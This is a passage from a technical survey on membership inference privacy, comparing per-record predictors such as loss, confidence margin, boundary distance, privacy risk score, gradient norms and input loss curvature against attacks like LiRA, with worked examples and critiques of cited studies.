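| (0.25, 0.70, 0.05) | 1.386 | 0.70 | 0.45 | −0.45 | −1.10 |

If the first class is the true label, the outputs (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) and (0.70, 0.15, 0.15) have the same loss because the loss depends only on the true label's probability. Their top-two margins differ (0.45 and 0.55) because the margin also depends on how the model divides the remaining 0.30. The output (0.25, 0.70, 0.05) is a confident mistake with a much higher loss, but its margin is also 0.45, so the top-two margin cannot distinguish a confident right answer from an equally confident wrong one.

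A developer has the labels, so she has little reason to use the top-two margin, which ignores them. If her model labels every training record correctly, the top-two margin equals the margin based on the true label, because the top class is always the true one. But if the model gets some training records wrong, the top-two margin can be as large for a confident mistake as for a confident correct prediction.

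Loss and scaled confidence rank a single model's records identically because both depend only on *p*ᵧ. LiRA's rescaling therefore doesn't help a developer who only wants to sort records.

With two classes and a correct prediction, the margin gives the same ranking too. The runner-up then has all of the remaining probability, so *m* = 2*p*ᵧ − 1, and

ℓ = −log((1 + *m*) / 2).

When a binary classifier predicts the correct label, the loss falls as the margin *m* grows, so sorting records by lowest loss or by highest margin gives the same order. When it predicts the wrong label, *m* = 1 − 2*p*ᵧ, where *p*ᵧ is the probability of the correct label, and the loss rises with the margin. For example, correct-label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 both give a margin of 0.8, but the losses are 0.105 and 2.303.

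With more than two classes, the rankings by loss and margin can differ. Let *e* = 1 − *p*ᵧ be the total probability that the model gives to wrong labels. When the prediction is correct, the runner-up has at most *e*, so 1 − *m* lies between *e* and 2*e*. Two correctly classified records can therefore swap places only if the larger *e* is no more than twice the smaller. After training, *e* often varies between records by factors of hundreds or more, so the margin usually gives almost the same ranking as the loss. It probably won't predict vulnerability much better.

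Pollock and colleagues describe the confidence margin as the basis of LiRA, but the closest quantity in LiRA uses the true label and the network's raw scores. Before producing probabilities, the network computes a raw score *z*ᵢ for each class. Carlini and colleagues show that the scaled confidence equals

*z*ᵧ − log Σ exp(*z*ⱼ), summing over all the wrong labels *j*.

The logarithm of the sum is a smooth version of the maximum, so the expression is close to *z*ᵧ minus the highest wrong score. With ten classes, the two differ by at most log 9, or about 2.2. Carlini and colleagues found that LiRA performed about as well with this raw-score margin, and they recommend it when the scores are available because it is easier to compute accurately.

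### Distance to the decision boundary

A classifier divides the space of possible inputs into regions, one for each label, that meet at decision boundaries. On a boundary, the two most probable labels have equal probabilities, so the margin is zero. A record with a large margin usually lies further inside its region, so its features must change more before the model predicts a different label.

For logistic regression, a simple two-class model, the relation is exact. The model computes *w*·*x* + *b* from the features *x*, using a vector of weights *w* and a constant *b*, and converts the result into a probability *p*. Choquette-Choo and colleagues give the distance from the boundary as

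log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) / ‖*w*‖,

where ‖*w*‖ is the length of the weight vector. The numerator is LiRA's scaled confidence. If ‖*w*‖ is 2, a record with a probability of 0.97 lies 3.48 / 2 = 1.74 from the boundary. Dividing every record's scaled confidence by the same number leaves their order unchanged, so distance and confidence carry the same information.

A deep network has no single ‖*w*‖. Its output may change steeply near one record and gently near another, so two records with equal confidence can lie at different distances from the boundary. Choquette-Choo and colleagues still expected the relation between confidence and distance to hold approximately, because earlier work suggests that deep networks are close to linear near real data.

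Their attack uses this relation when a model returns only labels. If the model mislabels a record, the attacker sets the record's distance to the decision boundary to zero. Otherwise, he starts from an input that the model labels differently and moves it along the boundary, as close to the record as he can. He calls the record a member if the remaining distance exceeds a threshold tuned on a shadow model. A cruder version adds random noise to the record many times and counts how often the label stays the same. On CIFAR-10, the boundary attack was at least as accurate as an attack with access to the full probabilities. On data other than images, the noise version came within four percentage points, using 10,000 queries.

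*Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* (2020) also reports that members typically lie further from the decision boundary than non-members, but this distance is hard to measure. According to *Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance* (2023), a search that accepts any wrong label misses the shortest distance for more than half of the records, while one that tries each wrong label in turn and continues with the nearest finds it for almost all. *OSLO* (2024) reports that label-only attacks typically need many queries and seldom identify many members at low false positive rates.

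Distance has the same ambiguity as loss, because an ordinary record can lie far from the decision boundary whether or not the model trained on it. In *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2020) measured this distance with full access to the models and gave their attacker the membership status of up to 80% of the records. They found that deep networks mostly behaved the same way on members and non-members. Boundary distance and gradients sometimes revealed slightly more than the probabilities did, but not enough for a reliable attack. Rezaei and Liu report averages and acknowledge that outliers may be easier to attack.

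A developer can read the model's probabilities, so she seldom needs to estimate distances to the decision boundary. Label-only attacks matter to her mainly because they show that attackers can still infer membership when the probabilities are hidden. MemGuard, a defence that adds noise to the published probabilities without changing the predicted label, left the accuracy of Choquette-Choo and colleagues' label-only attacks almost unchanged. A developer who uses such a defence should compute her predictors from the model's original outputs, since the noise can alter her ranking without making the records any safer from these attacks.

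### The privacy risk score

Song and Mittal tried to turn a model's output into a probability of membership for each record. Their privacy risk score is

*r* = Pr[the record is a member | the model's output on it].

They assume that half of the candidates are members. Bayes' rule then gives

*r* = Pr[output | member] / (Pr[output | member] + Pr[output | non-member]).

To estimate the two probabilities on the right, the attacker trains one shadow model on similar data and records its outputs on its own members and non-members. A full output has as many numbers as there are classes, too many to model with the 100 to 200 records per class available in two of their main datasets. Song and Mittal therefore reduce each output to one number, the modified entropy:

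−(1 − *p*ᵧ) log *p*ᵧ − Σ *p*ᵢ log(1 − *p*ᵢ), summing over the wrong labels *i*.

Ordinary entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability and ignores the true label. It is 0.75 for both outputs in the table, (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) and (0.25, 0.70, 0.05), although the first prediction is correct and the second is a mistake. Modified entropy falls as the correct label's probability rises and grows with the probability of any wrong label, so it is 0.18 for the correct prediction and 1.89 for the mistake.

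The attacker estimates the distributions separately for each class. Suppose that, in one class of the shadow model, 30% of members and 10% of non-members have a modified entropy in a certain narrow range. A record of that class whose modified entropy on the target model falls in the same range has a score of 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75. This score is the probability that the record is a member if half of the candidates are members; if only one in ten were, the probability would be 0.25.

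To test the score, Song and Mittal grouped records by score and compared each group's scores with the share of its records that were members. On three models trained on shopping data, the root mean square error was between 0.05 and 0.09. Earlier papers had measured risk with the output of a neural network trained to recognise members, which had an error of about 0.26. The scores were less accurate at the top of the scale. A score of 1 should mean certain membership, but on an undefended model trained on the Texas hospital records, only 85.4% of the records with that score were members. The records with a score of 1 included 21.2% of all members.

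This test shows that the score is a fairly accurate probability for groups of records, but not that it separates exposed members from safe ones. Two records of the same class with the same modified entropy receive the same score, even if the model's outputs for them would have been very different had it not been trained on them. Within a class, the score will usually be highest for members with low losses, which may be typical records that don't need protection.

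Song and Mittal retrained the Texas model without individual records and found that records with higher scores tended to show a larger change in modified entropy. They also found a correlation of 0.94 between a class's average score and its generalisation error, the gap between the model's performance on training and test records. Among the larger classes, average scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.90. The shadow model therefore provides an estimate of how well models do on unseen records of the same class, which the target's output on a member cannot provide. A developer could get that estimate without a shadow model by comparing her model's performance on training and test records class by class.

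Information about classes is still much coarser than information about individual records. Carlini and colleagues tested the attack that combines modified entropy with class thresholds. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it identified 0.1% of CIFAR-10 members and 1.4% of CIFAR-100 members, while LiRA, which calibrates to each record, identified 8.4% and 27.6%.

*SHAPR* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2021) tested how well the score predicts which members an attack will identify. It counted a score above 0.5 as a prediction of vulnerability and measured agreement by the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Across datasets, F1 ranged from 0.72 to 0.98 for the attack based on modified entropy and from 0.16 to 0.87 for LiRA. On census data, switching to LiRA lowered F1 from 0.97 to 0.16. Duddu and colleagues conclude that the score looked good in the first comparison because it and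 the attack both rely on modified entropy.

Their criticism is sound, but F1 is an awkward measure here because if an attack identifies 80% of the members, a predictor that marks every record as vulnerable has an F1 of 0.89. Duddu and colleagues also gave the attacker the whole training set as auxiliary data, so their LiRA figures are not comparable with those from the standard experiments.

### Overconfidence, regularisation and calibration

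Cross-entropy loss keeps falling as a model grows more confident in the correct labels, even after it has labelled every training record correctly. Raising the correct label's probability from 0.951 to 0.990 doesn't change the prediction, but it cuts the loss from 0.05 to 0.01. Training a network for long enough therefore pushes most of its training losses close to zero.

Rezaei and Liu found that when a network labelled an image correctly, it often gave the label a probability near 1, whether or not the image was in the training set. Attacks on correctly labelled images often did little better than random guessing. One attack on a CIFAR-100 model identified 98% of the members but also flagged 65% of the non-members. Its reported accuracy of 88% was high only because the test contained five members for every non-member.

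Overconfidence also makes records harder to rank, because rounding can make their margins appear tied. With two classes, correct-label probabilities of 0.9999 and 0.99999 give margins of 0.9998 and 0.99998. Both margins round to 1.000 at three decimals, although one loss is ten times the other. The scaled confidences, 9.2 and 11.5, still differ clearly. A developer should therefore compute these quantities from the raw scores, not from stored probabilities. Carlini and colleagues found that two algebraically identical formulas for the scaled confidence behaved differently because one loses accuracy when the probability is very close to 1.

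Regularisation methods keep a model from fitting its training set too closely, for example by penalising large weights, randomly altering the images during training or stopping early. They usually narrow the difference between losses on members and non-members. Jebreel and colleagues found that combining several of them substantially weakened LiRA while preserving the model's accuracy. In Song and Mittal's experiments, stopping training early on the shopping data lowered the accuracy of a confidence-threshold attack from 67.1% to 59.2%, but also reduced the model's test accuracy from 80.9% to 76.4%.

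A defence can lower the average risk without lowering the risk for every record. Song and Mittal also examined adversarial regularisation, which trains the model to mislead a simulated attacker. It reduced the average privacy risk score on the shopping data, and the attack's accuracy fell about as much as it did with early stopping. Before the defence, no member had a score above 0.8. Afterwards, 0.2% of members, or about 40 of the 19,732 people in the training set, scored at least 0.9, and 83.3% of the records scoring that high were members. The defence seems to have made those 40 or so people easier to identify.

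Regularisation can also change what a high training loss means. In a model that has fitted all its training records, those with the highest losses are likely to be unusual ones that it memorised late. In a strongly regularised model, many may be records it never fitted, whose losses would have been much the same if they had been left out of training. A loss-ranking rule that works on one model may therefore fail on the other, so a developer who changes the training procedure should recheck the rule.

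A model is calibrated if its probabilities match its accuracy. If a calibrated model is 80% confident in each of 1,000 answers, about 800 are right, whereas an overconfident model gets fewer right. *On the Impact of Uncertainty and Calibration on Likelihood-Ratio Membership Inference Attacks* (2024) analyses how calibration affects LiRA and similar attacks. According to Jebreel and colleagues' summary, the attacker's advantage grows as calibration worsens and shrinks as the model's uncertainty or the randomness in the data increases.

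A developer cannot protect her records by correcting the probabilities of a finished model. Temperature scaling, a common correction, divides all the raw scores by one number *T*, and a value above 1 makes the model less confident. With two classes, this divides every scaled confidence by *T*, which changes the losses but not their order. If the attacker applies the same correction to his shadow models, the "in" and "out" curves shrink by the same factor as the target's output, and the likelihood ratio does not change. Protection has to come from training a model whose outputs for members and non-members are more alike.

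With more than two classes, temperature scaling can change the rankings. The outputs (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) and (0.70, 0.15, 0.15) have the same loss, 0.357. With *T* = 2, the true label's probability falls to 0.536 in the first and 0.519 in the second, so their losses become 0.623 and 0.655. The second output now has the higher loss but still has the larger margin, 0.28 against 0.22. Temperature scaling does not change the predicted labels or the decision boundary, so a label-only attacker would see no difference.

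## Parameter gradient norm and input gradient norm

The parameter gradient norm measures how steeply a record's loss changes when the model's weights change slightly, and the input gradient norm measures the same for slight changes in the record's features. Computing either norm requires access to the weights, which an outside attacker often lacks. A developer can get both from one backward pass through the network per record, the same calculation that training uses.

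### Two gradients of one loss

Let θ stand for the weights and *x* for the record's features. The parameter gradient, ∇_θ ℓ, lists the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight, and its norm is the length of that list as a vector:

‖∇_θ ℓ‖ = √(Σ (∂ℓ/∂θₖ)²), summing over all the weights *k*.

The input gradient, ∇ₓ ℓ, has one entry for each feature, such as a pixel's brightness or a patient's age, and its norm is calculated the same way.

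Training moves the weights against the gradient, so a training step on a record with a large parameter gradient would still change them substantially. Rezaei and Liu interpret a large parameter gradient as a hint that the record is a non-member, because the model would have to change a lot to fit it. They interpret a large input gradient similarly, because the model would be more confident about some slightly different input. Among known members, a large gradient, like a high loss, may instead indicate an unusual record that the model fitted late or never fitted.

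The input gradient also depends on the units of the features. If a developer records age in months instead of years and the model's predictions stay the same, the derivative with respect to age shrinks by a factor of twelve. Age then counts for less in every record's norm, and the ranking of records may change. Image pixels share one scale, but a developer with a table of mixed measurements should standardise the columns first.

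### The last layer

The gradient has a simple exact form in the last layer of a classifier. The earlier layers turn the input into a feature vector *h*. The last layer multiplies *h* by a matrix of weights *W* to get the raw scores *z* = *Wh*, which the model then converts into probabilities *p*. In terms of the raw scores, the cross-entropy loss is

ℓ = −*z*ᵧ + log Σ exp(*z*ⱼ).

Differentiating with respect to *z*ⱼ gives *p*ⱼ − *u*ⱼ, where *u* is the one-hot label, a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Since *z*ⱼ is the sum of the products *W*ⱼₖ*h*ₖ, the chain rule gives

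∂ℓ/∂*W*ⱼₖ = (*p*ⱼ − *u*ⱼ) *h*ₖ.

Each entry of the gradient is one entry of the error vector, *p* − *u*, times one entry of the feature vector. Mathematicians call such a table of products an outer product, and its length is the product of the two lengths:

‖∂ℓ/∂*W*‖ = ‖*p* − *u*‖ · ‖*h*‖.

For the output (0.70, 0.25, 0.05), with the first class correct and a feature vector of length 10, the error vector is (−0.30, 0.25, 0.05). Its length is √0.155 = 0.394, so the gradient norm is 10 × 0.394 = 3.94. The table adds two other outputs from the discussion of the confidence margin and one record that the model has fitted almost perfectly.

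| Output | Loss | Length of error vector | Gradient norm, ‖*h*‖ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) | 0.357 | 0.394 | 3.94 |
| (0.70, 0.15, 0.15) | 0.357 | 0.367 | 3.67 |
| (0.25, 0.70, 0.05) | 1.386 | 1.027 | 10.27 |
| (0.999, 0.001, 0) | 0.001 | 0.0014 | 0.014 |

Unlike the confidence margin, the gradient norm distinguishes the confident mistake in the third row from the equally confident correct answer in the first. But it adds little information beyond the loss, for much the same reason as the margin. The error vector's entry for the correct class is −*e*, where *e* is again 1 − *p*ᵧ, and its other entries are positive and add up to *e*, so its length lies between *e* and about 1.41*e*. If two records have feature vectors of equal length, the gradient norm can rank them differently from the loss only if their values of *e* differ by a factor of less than 1.41. After training,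 *e* usually varies far more than that, so the last-layer norm ranks records in largely the same order as the loss.

When *p*ᵧ is close to 0, the gradient norm levels off while the loss keeps growing. If *p*ᵧ falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the loss doubles from 4.6 to 9.2, but *e* only rises from 0.99 to 0.9999. This difference affects averages and correlations more than rankings.

Any further information in the last-layer norm comes from the feature vector *h*. Suppose two records have the same error vector, but their feature vectors have lengths 5 and 15, so the second record's gradient norm is three times as large. A training step of size η on one record alone changes its raw scores by −η(*p* − *u*)‖*h*‖², so the same step would move the second record's scores nine times as far. A record with a long feature vector can therefore affect its own prediction more.

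The length of *h* does not show whether other records move the weights in the same direction. If the training set contains hundreds of pigeons with nearly identical feature vectors, leaving one out barely changes the weights, however long its vector is. Leverage, covered in a later section, accounts for this by weighting gradients by the inverse Hessian.

The error vector also governs the gradients in the rest of the network. By the chain rule,

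∇_θ ℓ = *J*_θᵀ (*p* − *u*) and ∇ₓ ℓ = *J*ₓᵀ (*p* − *u*),

where *J*_θ and *J*ₓ hold the derivatives of the raw scores with respect to the weights and the features. As the model fits a record, *p* − *u* shrinks towards zero, and both gradients usually shrink with it.

In logistic regression, the parameter gradient norm is (1 − *p*ᵧ)‖*x*‖, ignoring the constant term, and the input gradient norm is (1 − *p*ᵧ)‖*w*‖, where *w* is the vector of weights. Because ‖*w*‖ is the same for every record, the input gradient norm ranks records exactly as the loss does. In a deep network, the local steepness *J*ₓ varies from record to record, and only that variation can make the input gradient ranking differ substantially from the loss ranking.

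### Gradients summed over training

A developer who records gradient norms throughout training can combine them into a score that distinguishes records whose final norms are equal. Suppose a photograph of a pigeon and one of a rare bird both end training with a gradient norm of 0.014. The pigeon's norm was 4 for the first five passes through the data, then fell almost to zero because the model had learned the label from similar pictures. The rare bird's norm stayed at 4 for forty passes. The square root of the sum of the squared norms is about 8.9 for the pigeon and 25.3 for the rare bird, which the model took longer to fit.

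This sum has a precise meaning in differential privacy. In the usual method of private training, the developer computes each record's gradient, shortens any gradient longer than a limit *C*, combines the gradients and adds random noise. The standard analysis assumes the worst case, that every record contributes a gradient of length *C* at every step. In *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Rényi Filter*, Feldman and Zrnic (2020) instead estimate each record's privacy loss separately, since typical records lose little privacy in most steps. Their filter keeps each record's running total within a fixed budget, even though later steps depend on earlier results.

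*Understanding Practical Membership Privacy of Deep Learning* (Tobaben, Pradhan and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of this accounting for normally distributed noise. If record *i* has gradient norm *g*ᵢₜ at step *t*, its total privacy loss satisfies

μᵢ ∝ √(Σ *g*ᵢₜ²), summing over the steps *t*.

The number μ limits how well any attack can detect the record. Detection is at least as hard as telling whether a single number came from a bell curve centred on 0 or one centred on μ, both with a standard deviation of 1.

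Suppose *C* is 1, the noise added to the summed gradient has a standard deviation of 10, and training takes 100 steps, each using all the records. The standard analysis gives every record μ = √100 / 10 = 1. A record whose gradient norm is 1 for 20 steps and 0.1 for the other 80 has μ = √20.8 / 10 = 0.46. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, any attack can detect a record with μ = 1 at most 1.8% of the time, and one with μ = 0.46 at most about 0.4% of the time.

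The guarantee depends entirely on the noise. Ordinary training adds none, so the formula gives no finite limit for any record. Tobaben and colleagues tested whether the sum might still rank records correctly.

### A test on fine-tuned image classifiers

Tobaben and colleagues took large image networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained a new last layer on each of six small datasets. At every step, they recorded the gradient norm of every record, including non-members and records outside the current batch. They measured vulnerability with LiRA, using 256 shadow models.

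This setup is the last-layer case. The earlier layers never change, so a record's feature vector *h* stays fixed. Apart from a small term for the layer's biases, the summed norm is therefore ‖*h*‖ times the square root of the sum of the squared error lengths. The experiment in effect tests a record's history of errors, weighted by the fixed length of its feature vector.

The researchers sorted the records by summed norm, divided them into bins, and calculated LiRA's true positive rate in each bin. They then converted the norms and rates to percentiles and computed *R*², which is 1 if the two agree perfectly. The table gives results from the June 2024 version of the paper for one of the two networks, a vision transformer with 85.8 million parameters.

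| Dataset | Classes | Training records | *R*² at 10% false positives | *R*² at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch Camelyon (tissue images) | 2 | 512 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 640 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 10 | 640 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Pets | 37 | 1,184 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Resics45 (aerial scenes) | 45 | 1,440 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 1,600 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

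These values are high, but they describe bins of records. Averaging within a bin removes most of the differences between individual records, and converting to percentiles discards the size of the differences between bins. Suppose LiRA identifies 5% of the records in the lowest of ten equal bins, 6% in the next, and so on up to 14% in the highest. The percentiles agree perfectly, so *R*² is 1. But a developer who protects the top bin gets a precision of 14%, against a base rate of 9.5%, and the bin explains less than 1% of the variation in whether LiRA identifies an individual record.

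The experiment therefore shows that exposure rises with the summed norm on average, but it does not show how many of the top 100 records are vulnerable. Pollock and colleagues measured the precision of final gradient norms directly. A later section compares their results with those for other predictors.

The paper's conclusion about which training steps are most predictive changed between versions. In the version listed for the ICLR 2024 conference, Tobaben and colleagues reported that large gradients at the end of training were strongly correlated with vulnerability. They had examined two datasets and found the correlation stronger when they used only the last 20 or last 5 steps. By June they had examined six datasets and divided training into tenths. Gradient norms still correlated with vulnerability, but on most datasets the norms from any one tenth predicted it about as well as the norms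 from the whole of training, and on some the early steps did relatively better.

Any tenth of training works about as well as the whole, which suggests that these records kept roughly the same order throughout. This is plausible for a single layer trained on fixed features and a few hundred images. It is less likely in a deep network trained from scratch, where almost every gradient may be close to zero by the end. Tobaben and colleagues acknowledge that they fine-tuned only part of each network. Their datasets also had the same number of records in every class, so the experiment does not cover the minority classes in which they expect higher vulnerability.

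The distance from a record's feature vector to the nearest member's, a predictor that does not use the error, correlated with vulnerability on four of the six datasets but not on Patch Camelyon or Resics45. Being far from other records thus seems to matter on some data, and the length of *h* does not measure that distance.

Summing a record's gradient norms over training also takes more computation than measuring the norm once at the end. Training software normally adds up the gradients of a whole batch without storing each record's gradient separately. Tracking every record's norm at every step required much more computation, though each of these small models still trained in less than an hour. A developer who did not save the norms during training has to retrain the model or approximate the sum from saved checkpoints.

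### The gradient likelihood ratio attack

A gradient's norm gives only its length, but an attacker who has the model's weights can also use its direction. *Gaussian Membership Inference Privacy* (Leemann, Pawelczyk and Kasneci, 2023) introduces the gradient likelihood ratio attack (GLiR), which uses both without training shadow models.

Suppose that in one training step the model's owner averages the gradients of *n* records, and the attacker sees the average. The attacker also computes the gradient *g* of a candidate record. If the candidate was not in the batch, the average varies around the population's mean gradient μ₀ with covariance Σ/*n*, where Σ is the covariance of individual records' gradients. If the candidate was in the batch, the average's expected value shifts by (*g* − μ₀)/*n*. The attacker compares the likelihoods of the observed average in the two cases, as in LiRA, but calculates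 them with a formula instead of using shadow models.

For normal distributions, and ignoring a small change in variance, the distance between the two centres in standard deviations is

*D* = √((*g* − μ₀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*g* − μ₀) / *n*).

The numerator is the squared distance of the candidate's gradient from the average gradient, measured in units of the usual variation in each direction. With a batch of 100, a record 5 units away has *D* = 0.5, and one 20 units away has *D* = 2. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attacker would detect the first record about 0.5% of the time and the second about 14% of the time.

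This explains why the raw norm is only a rough guide to exposure. A long gradient in a direction where gradients vary a lot can be harder to detect than a shorter one in a direction that few other records share. For a typical record, the average squared distance equals the number of parameters, so *D* rises with model size and falls with batch size. Leemann and colleagues' analysis likewise relates the attacker's success to the batch size, the number of parameters and the data.

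It also leads to a different kind of privacy guarantee. Differential privacy assumes that the attacker may know, or even choose, every other record, so only added noise can hide the target record. Leemann and colleagues assume that the attacker does not know the rest of the training set. The gradients of those other records then act as noise, and ordinary training offers some protection without adding more.

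They argue that their guarantee also protects the most vulnerable people, because it limits the attacker's true positive rate at every false positive rate, including very low ones. But those rates are averages over records drawn at random from the population, so a rare record whose gradient is far from all the others can be much more exposed than average even when the guarantee holds.

For a finished model, the attacker uses GLiR to test the candidate's gradient itself. *LeakBoost* (2026) describes the test's two hypotheses as Gaussian distributions with the same covariance but different centres. The distribution for non-members is centred on the population's mean gradient, and the one for members is shifted towards the training set's mean gradient. In *LeakBoost*, the attacker first alters the image to exaggerate differences between members and non-members in the network's inner layers,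 then runs GLiR unchanged on the altered image.

A developer could rank her members by the standardised distance, but Σ is hard to estimate and invert because it has as many rows and columns as the model has parameters.

### Seven summaries of each gradient

Rezaei and Liu tested on nine image classifiers how well much simpler gradient summaries separate members from non-members. They reduced each gradient to seven numbers: the sum of its absolute entries, its Euclidean length, its largest and smallest absolute entries, its mean, its skewness (how lopsided the entries are) and its kurtosis (how often extreme values occur). They fitted one logistic regression to the seven numbers from the parameter gradients and another to the seven from the input gradients.

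For images that the model labelled correctly, the attacks had little success on eight of the nine classifiers. Accuracy ranged from 49% to 58% with parameter gradients and from 50% to 57% with input gradients, where guessing gives 50%. On the ninth, a DenseNet (a deep image network) trained on CIFAR-100, accuracy was about 70% with either gradient, and the false positive rates were 8% and 6%. An attack on the same model's probabilities reached 61%, with a false positive rate of 77%. If the accuracy gives members and non-members equal weight, each gradient attack found about 47% of the members.

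That DenseNet had a training accuracy of 99.98% and a test accuracy of 82.8%. Another DenseNet, trained on CIFAR-10, had a training accuracy of 100% and a test accuracy of 95.5%, and the gradient attacks on it reached only about 55%. Fitting every member is therefore not enough to make gradients revealing. Gradients probably help when the model fits members much better than it fits the non-members it classifies correctly.

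The accuracies with the two gradients were within three percentage points of each other on all nine classifiers. This is unsurprising because, by the chain rule, both gradients have the error vector *p* − *u* as a factor. A developer who has computed one norm may learn little from computing the other.

Rezaei and Liu conclude that gradients reveal less about mislabelled images than probabilities do, but in their own figures gradients did better on both AlexNets, an older type of image network. On CIFAR-100, for example, parameter gradients reached 67% and probabilities 55%. These figures are averages over many records, so they do not show whether a large gradient identifies the members that LiRA would find.

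### From slope to curvature

At a record that the model has fitted well, the input gradient is usually close to zero whether the record is typical or memorised, so it is a poor guide to how the loss changes further away. The loss may stay low for many pictures similar to a typical pigeon picture, but rise quickly around a memorised outlier because the model has learned to give the right answer only in a small region around that example.

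The second derivative measures this difference. If the slope is zero and the second derivative in some direction is *c*, moving a distance δ in that direction raises the loss by about *c*δ²/2. With δ = 0.2, the increase is 0.002 if *c* is 0.1 and 1.0 if *c* is 50.

An image has thousands of pixels, so the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input form a large matrix, the Hessian *H*. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions. In *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links*, Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2024) define input loss curvature as the sum of the absolute values of these eigenvalues. They write this as the trace, tr(*H*), which is the sum of the eigenvalues with their signs and equals the sum of absolute values only if no eigenvalue is negative.

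Their experiments use yet another quantity, tr(*H*²), the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which they can estimate without building the matrix:

1. Draw a random vector *v* with entries of +1 and −1.
2. Compute the input gradient at *x* and at the slightly shifted point *x* + 0.001*v*.
3. Square the length of the difference between the two gradients.
4. Repeat with ten random vectors and average the results.

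The difference between the gradients is approximately proportional to *Hv*, and the average squared length of *Hv* is tr(*H*²). The three versions of curvature can differ a lot. For eigenvalues of 3 and −3, the trace is 0, the sum of absolute values is 6 and the sum of squares is 18. Developers comparing results between papers need to check which version each paper uses.

This takes eleven gradient computations per record and no retraining. Ravikumar and colleagues credit Garg and others with discovering in 2023 that curvature closely tracks Feldman's memorisation score while taking about a thousandth of the computation. They ranked ImageNet pictures by curvature with a single network and found that prototypical examples of each class had low curvature, while rare or difficult ones had high curvature.

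Curvature is related to the loss, however. In logistic regression the Hessian's trace is *p*(1 − *p*)‖*w*‖², which depends on the record only through its predicted probability. Among records the model labels correctly, curvature therefore gives the same ranking as the loss. In a deep network, curvature can add information because the network's output bends more sharply around some records than others, but like the loss, it tends to shrink as the predicted probability of the correct label approaches 1.

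### Curvature, memorisation and differential privacy

Ravikumar and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for the link between curvature and memorisation. With high probability, they show,

|mem(*A*, *S*, *i*)| ≤ (average curvature at record *i* of models trained without it) / *L* + *c*₁,

where *L* is an upper limit on the loss. The theorem relies on several assumptions:

- Leaving out any one record changes the expected loss on new data by at most β.
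- The average training loss is within γ of the expected loss on new data.
- The expected loss exceeds the lowest achievable loss by at most Δ, whatever the training set.
- The Hessian changes smoothly as the input changes.
- The training set contains another record very close to record *i*.

The last of these is a poor fit for the records that matter most, because a lone outlier has no close neighbour. Ravikumar and colleagues suggest that a similar record of the same class may be enough, but a more distant neighbour makes *c*₁ larger.

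The constant *c*₁ includes the term (4*m* − 1)γ/*L*, where *m* is the number of training records. With 50,000 records, a loss limit of 1 and a γ of 0.001, this term alone is about 200. A memorisation score cannot exceed 1, so the inequality would hold whatever a record's curvature. The theorem gives a reason to look for a relationship but does not establish that curvature predicts memorisation in models of realistic size.

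The curvature in the theorem also belongs to models trained without the record, which a developer with a single trained model does not have.

The experimental evidence for a link between curvature and memorisation is more encouraging. Ravikumar and colleagues used 1,000 CIFAR-100 models and 100 ImageNet models that Feldman and Zhang had trained on random subsets, and averaged each record's curvature over all the models for its dataset. They divided the records into 50 bins by memorisation score and plotted each bin's mean score against its highest curvature. The points lay close to a straight line except at the extremes, where the fit was worse, especially for ImageNet. The fit improved when they allowed for the number of records in each bin.

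A clean trend can hide a lot of variation between individual records, as with Tobaben and colleagues' bins. Each bin's maximum also doesn't show how many memorised records have low curvature, and a bin with more records tends to have a higher maximum by chance. Because the results average over 1,000 models, they don't show how well curvature from a single model would perform.

Two other theorems concern differential privacy. In its basic form, a training procedure has privacy parameter ε if adding or removing one record changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most *e*^ε, where *e* here is the base of natural logarithms. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. For such a procedure,

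mem(*A*, *S*, *i*) ≤ 1 − *e*^(−ε).

The proof does not use the assumptions about curvature. If models label the record correctly with probability *a* when trained with it and *b* when trained without it, differential privacy requires *b* ≥ *a* · *e*^(−ε), so *a* − *b* is at most *a*(1 − *e*^(−ε)). Because *a* cannot exceed 1, the difference is at most 0.095 when ε is 0.1, 0.63 when ε is 1 and 0.99995 when ε is 10.

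To test this, Ravikumar and colleagues took the 500 most memorised CIFAR-100 records, included a random half of them in each of 240 private training runs, and estimated their memorisation at values of ε from 1 to 50. Memorisation rose with ε but stayed well below the limit. Only the runs with ε = 1 really test the inequality, because from ε = 10 upwards the limit is almost 1, the highest possible score.

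The remaining theorem limits the average curvature of a private model to *L*(*m* + 1)(1 − *e*^(−ε)) plus a constant, under similar assumptions about stability, generalisation and bias. Ravikumar and colleagues trained private models with ε from 5 to 100 and found that average curvature followed the predicted curve closely. But 1 − *e*^(−ε) rises only from 0.993 to 1 over that range. Nearly all of the curve's shape comes from *L*, which they allowed to vary with ε and fitted to the models' losses. The match therefore shows mainly that average curvature changes with the loss.

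### Curvature in diffusion models

Diffusion models generate images by starting from random noise and removing it in stages. They sometimes reproduce training images. In *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether they could detect this from the curvature of the loss, without generating thousands of images. They trained models on 128 to 4,096 ImageNet pictures and on 128 or 10,240 pictures of faces.

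Average curvature on the training images rose with the share of generated images that were copies. But it began to rise before any copying, so the increase alone was not a reliable warning. A split between the average curvature on held-out images and the average on training images was a better sign. Loss on the held-out images fell throughout, so it gave no warning.

Curvature was less useful for ranking individual images than for judging a whole model. When the model began copying training images, the copied images had higher curvature than the others. Once it was reproducing every training image, an image's curvature did not predict how often the model reproduced it.

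Sule and colleagues then defined memorisation by comparison with a model trained without the image, as Feldman does. Their score is the expected difference in the log-probability of generating the image between models trained with it and models trained without it. They prove a limit on this score whose main term, when the model is overfitting, is

(3/2) · κᵢ · *d*ᵢ²,

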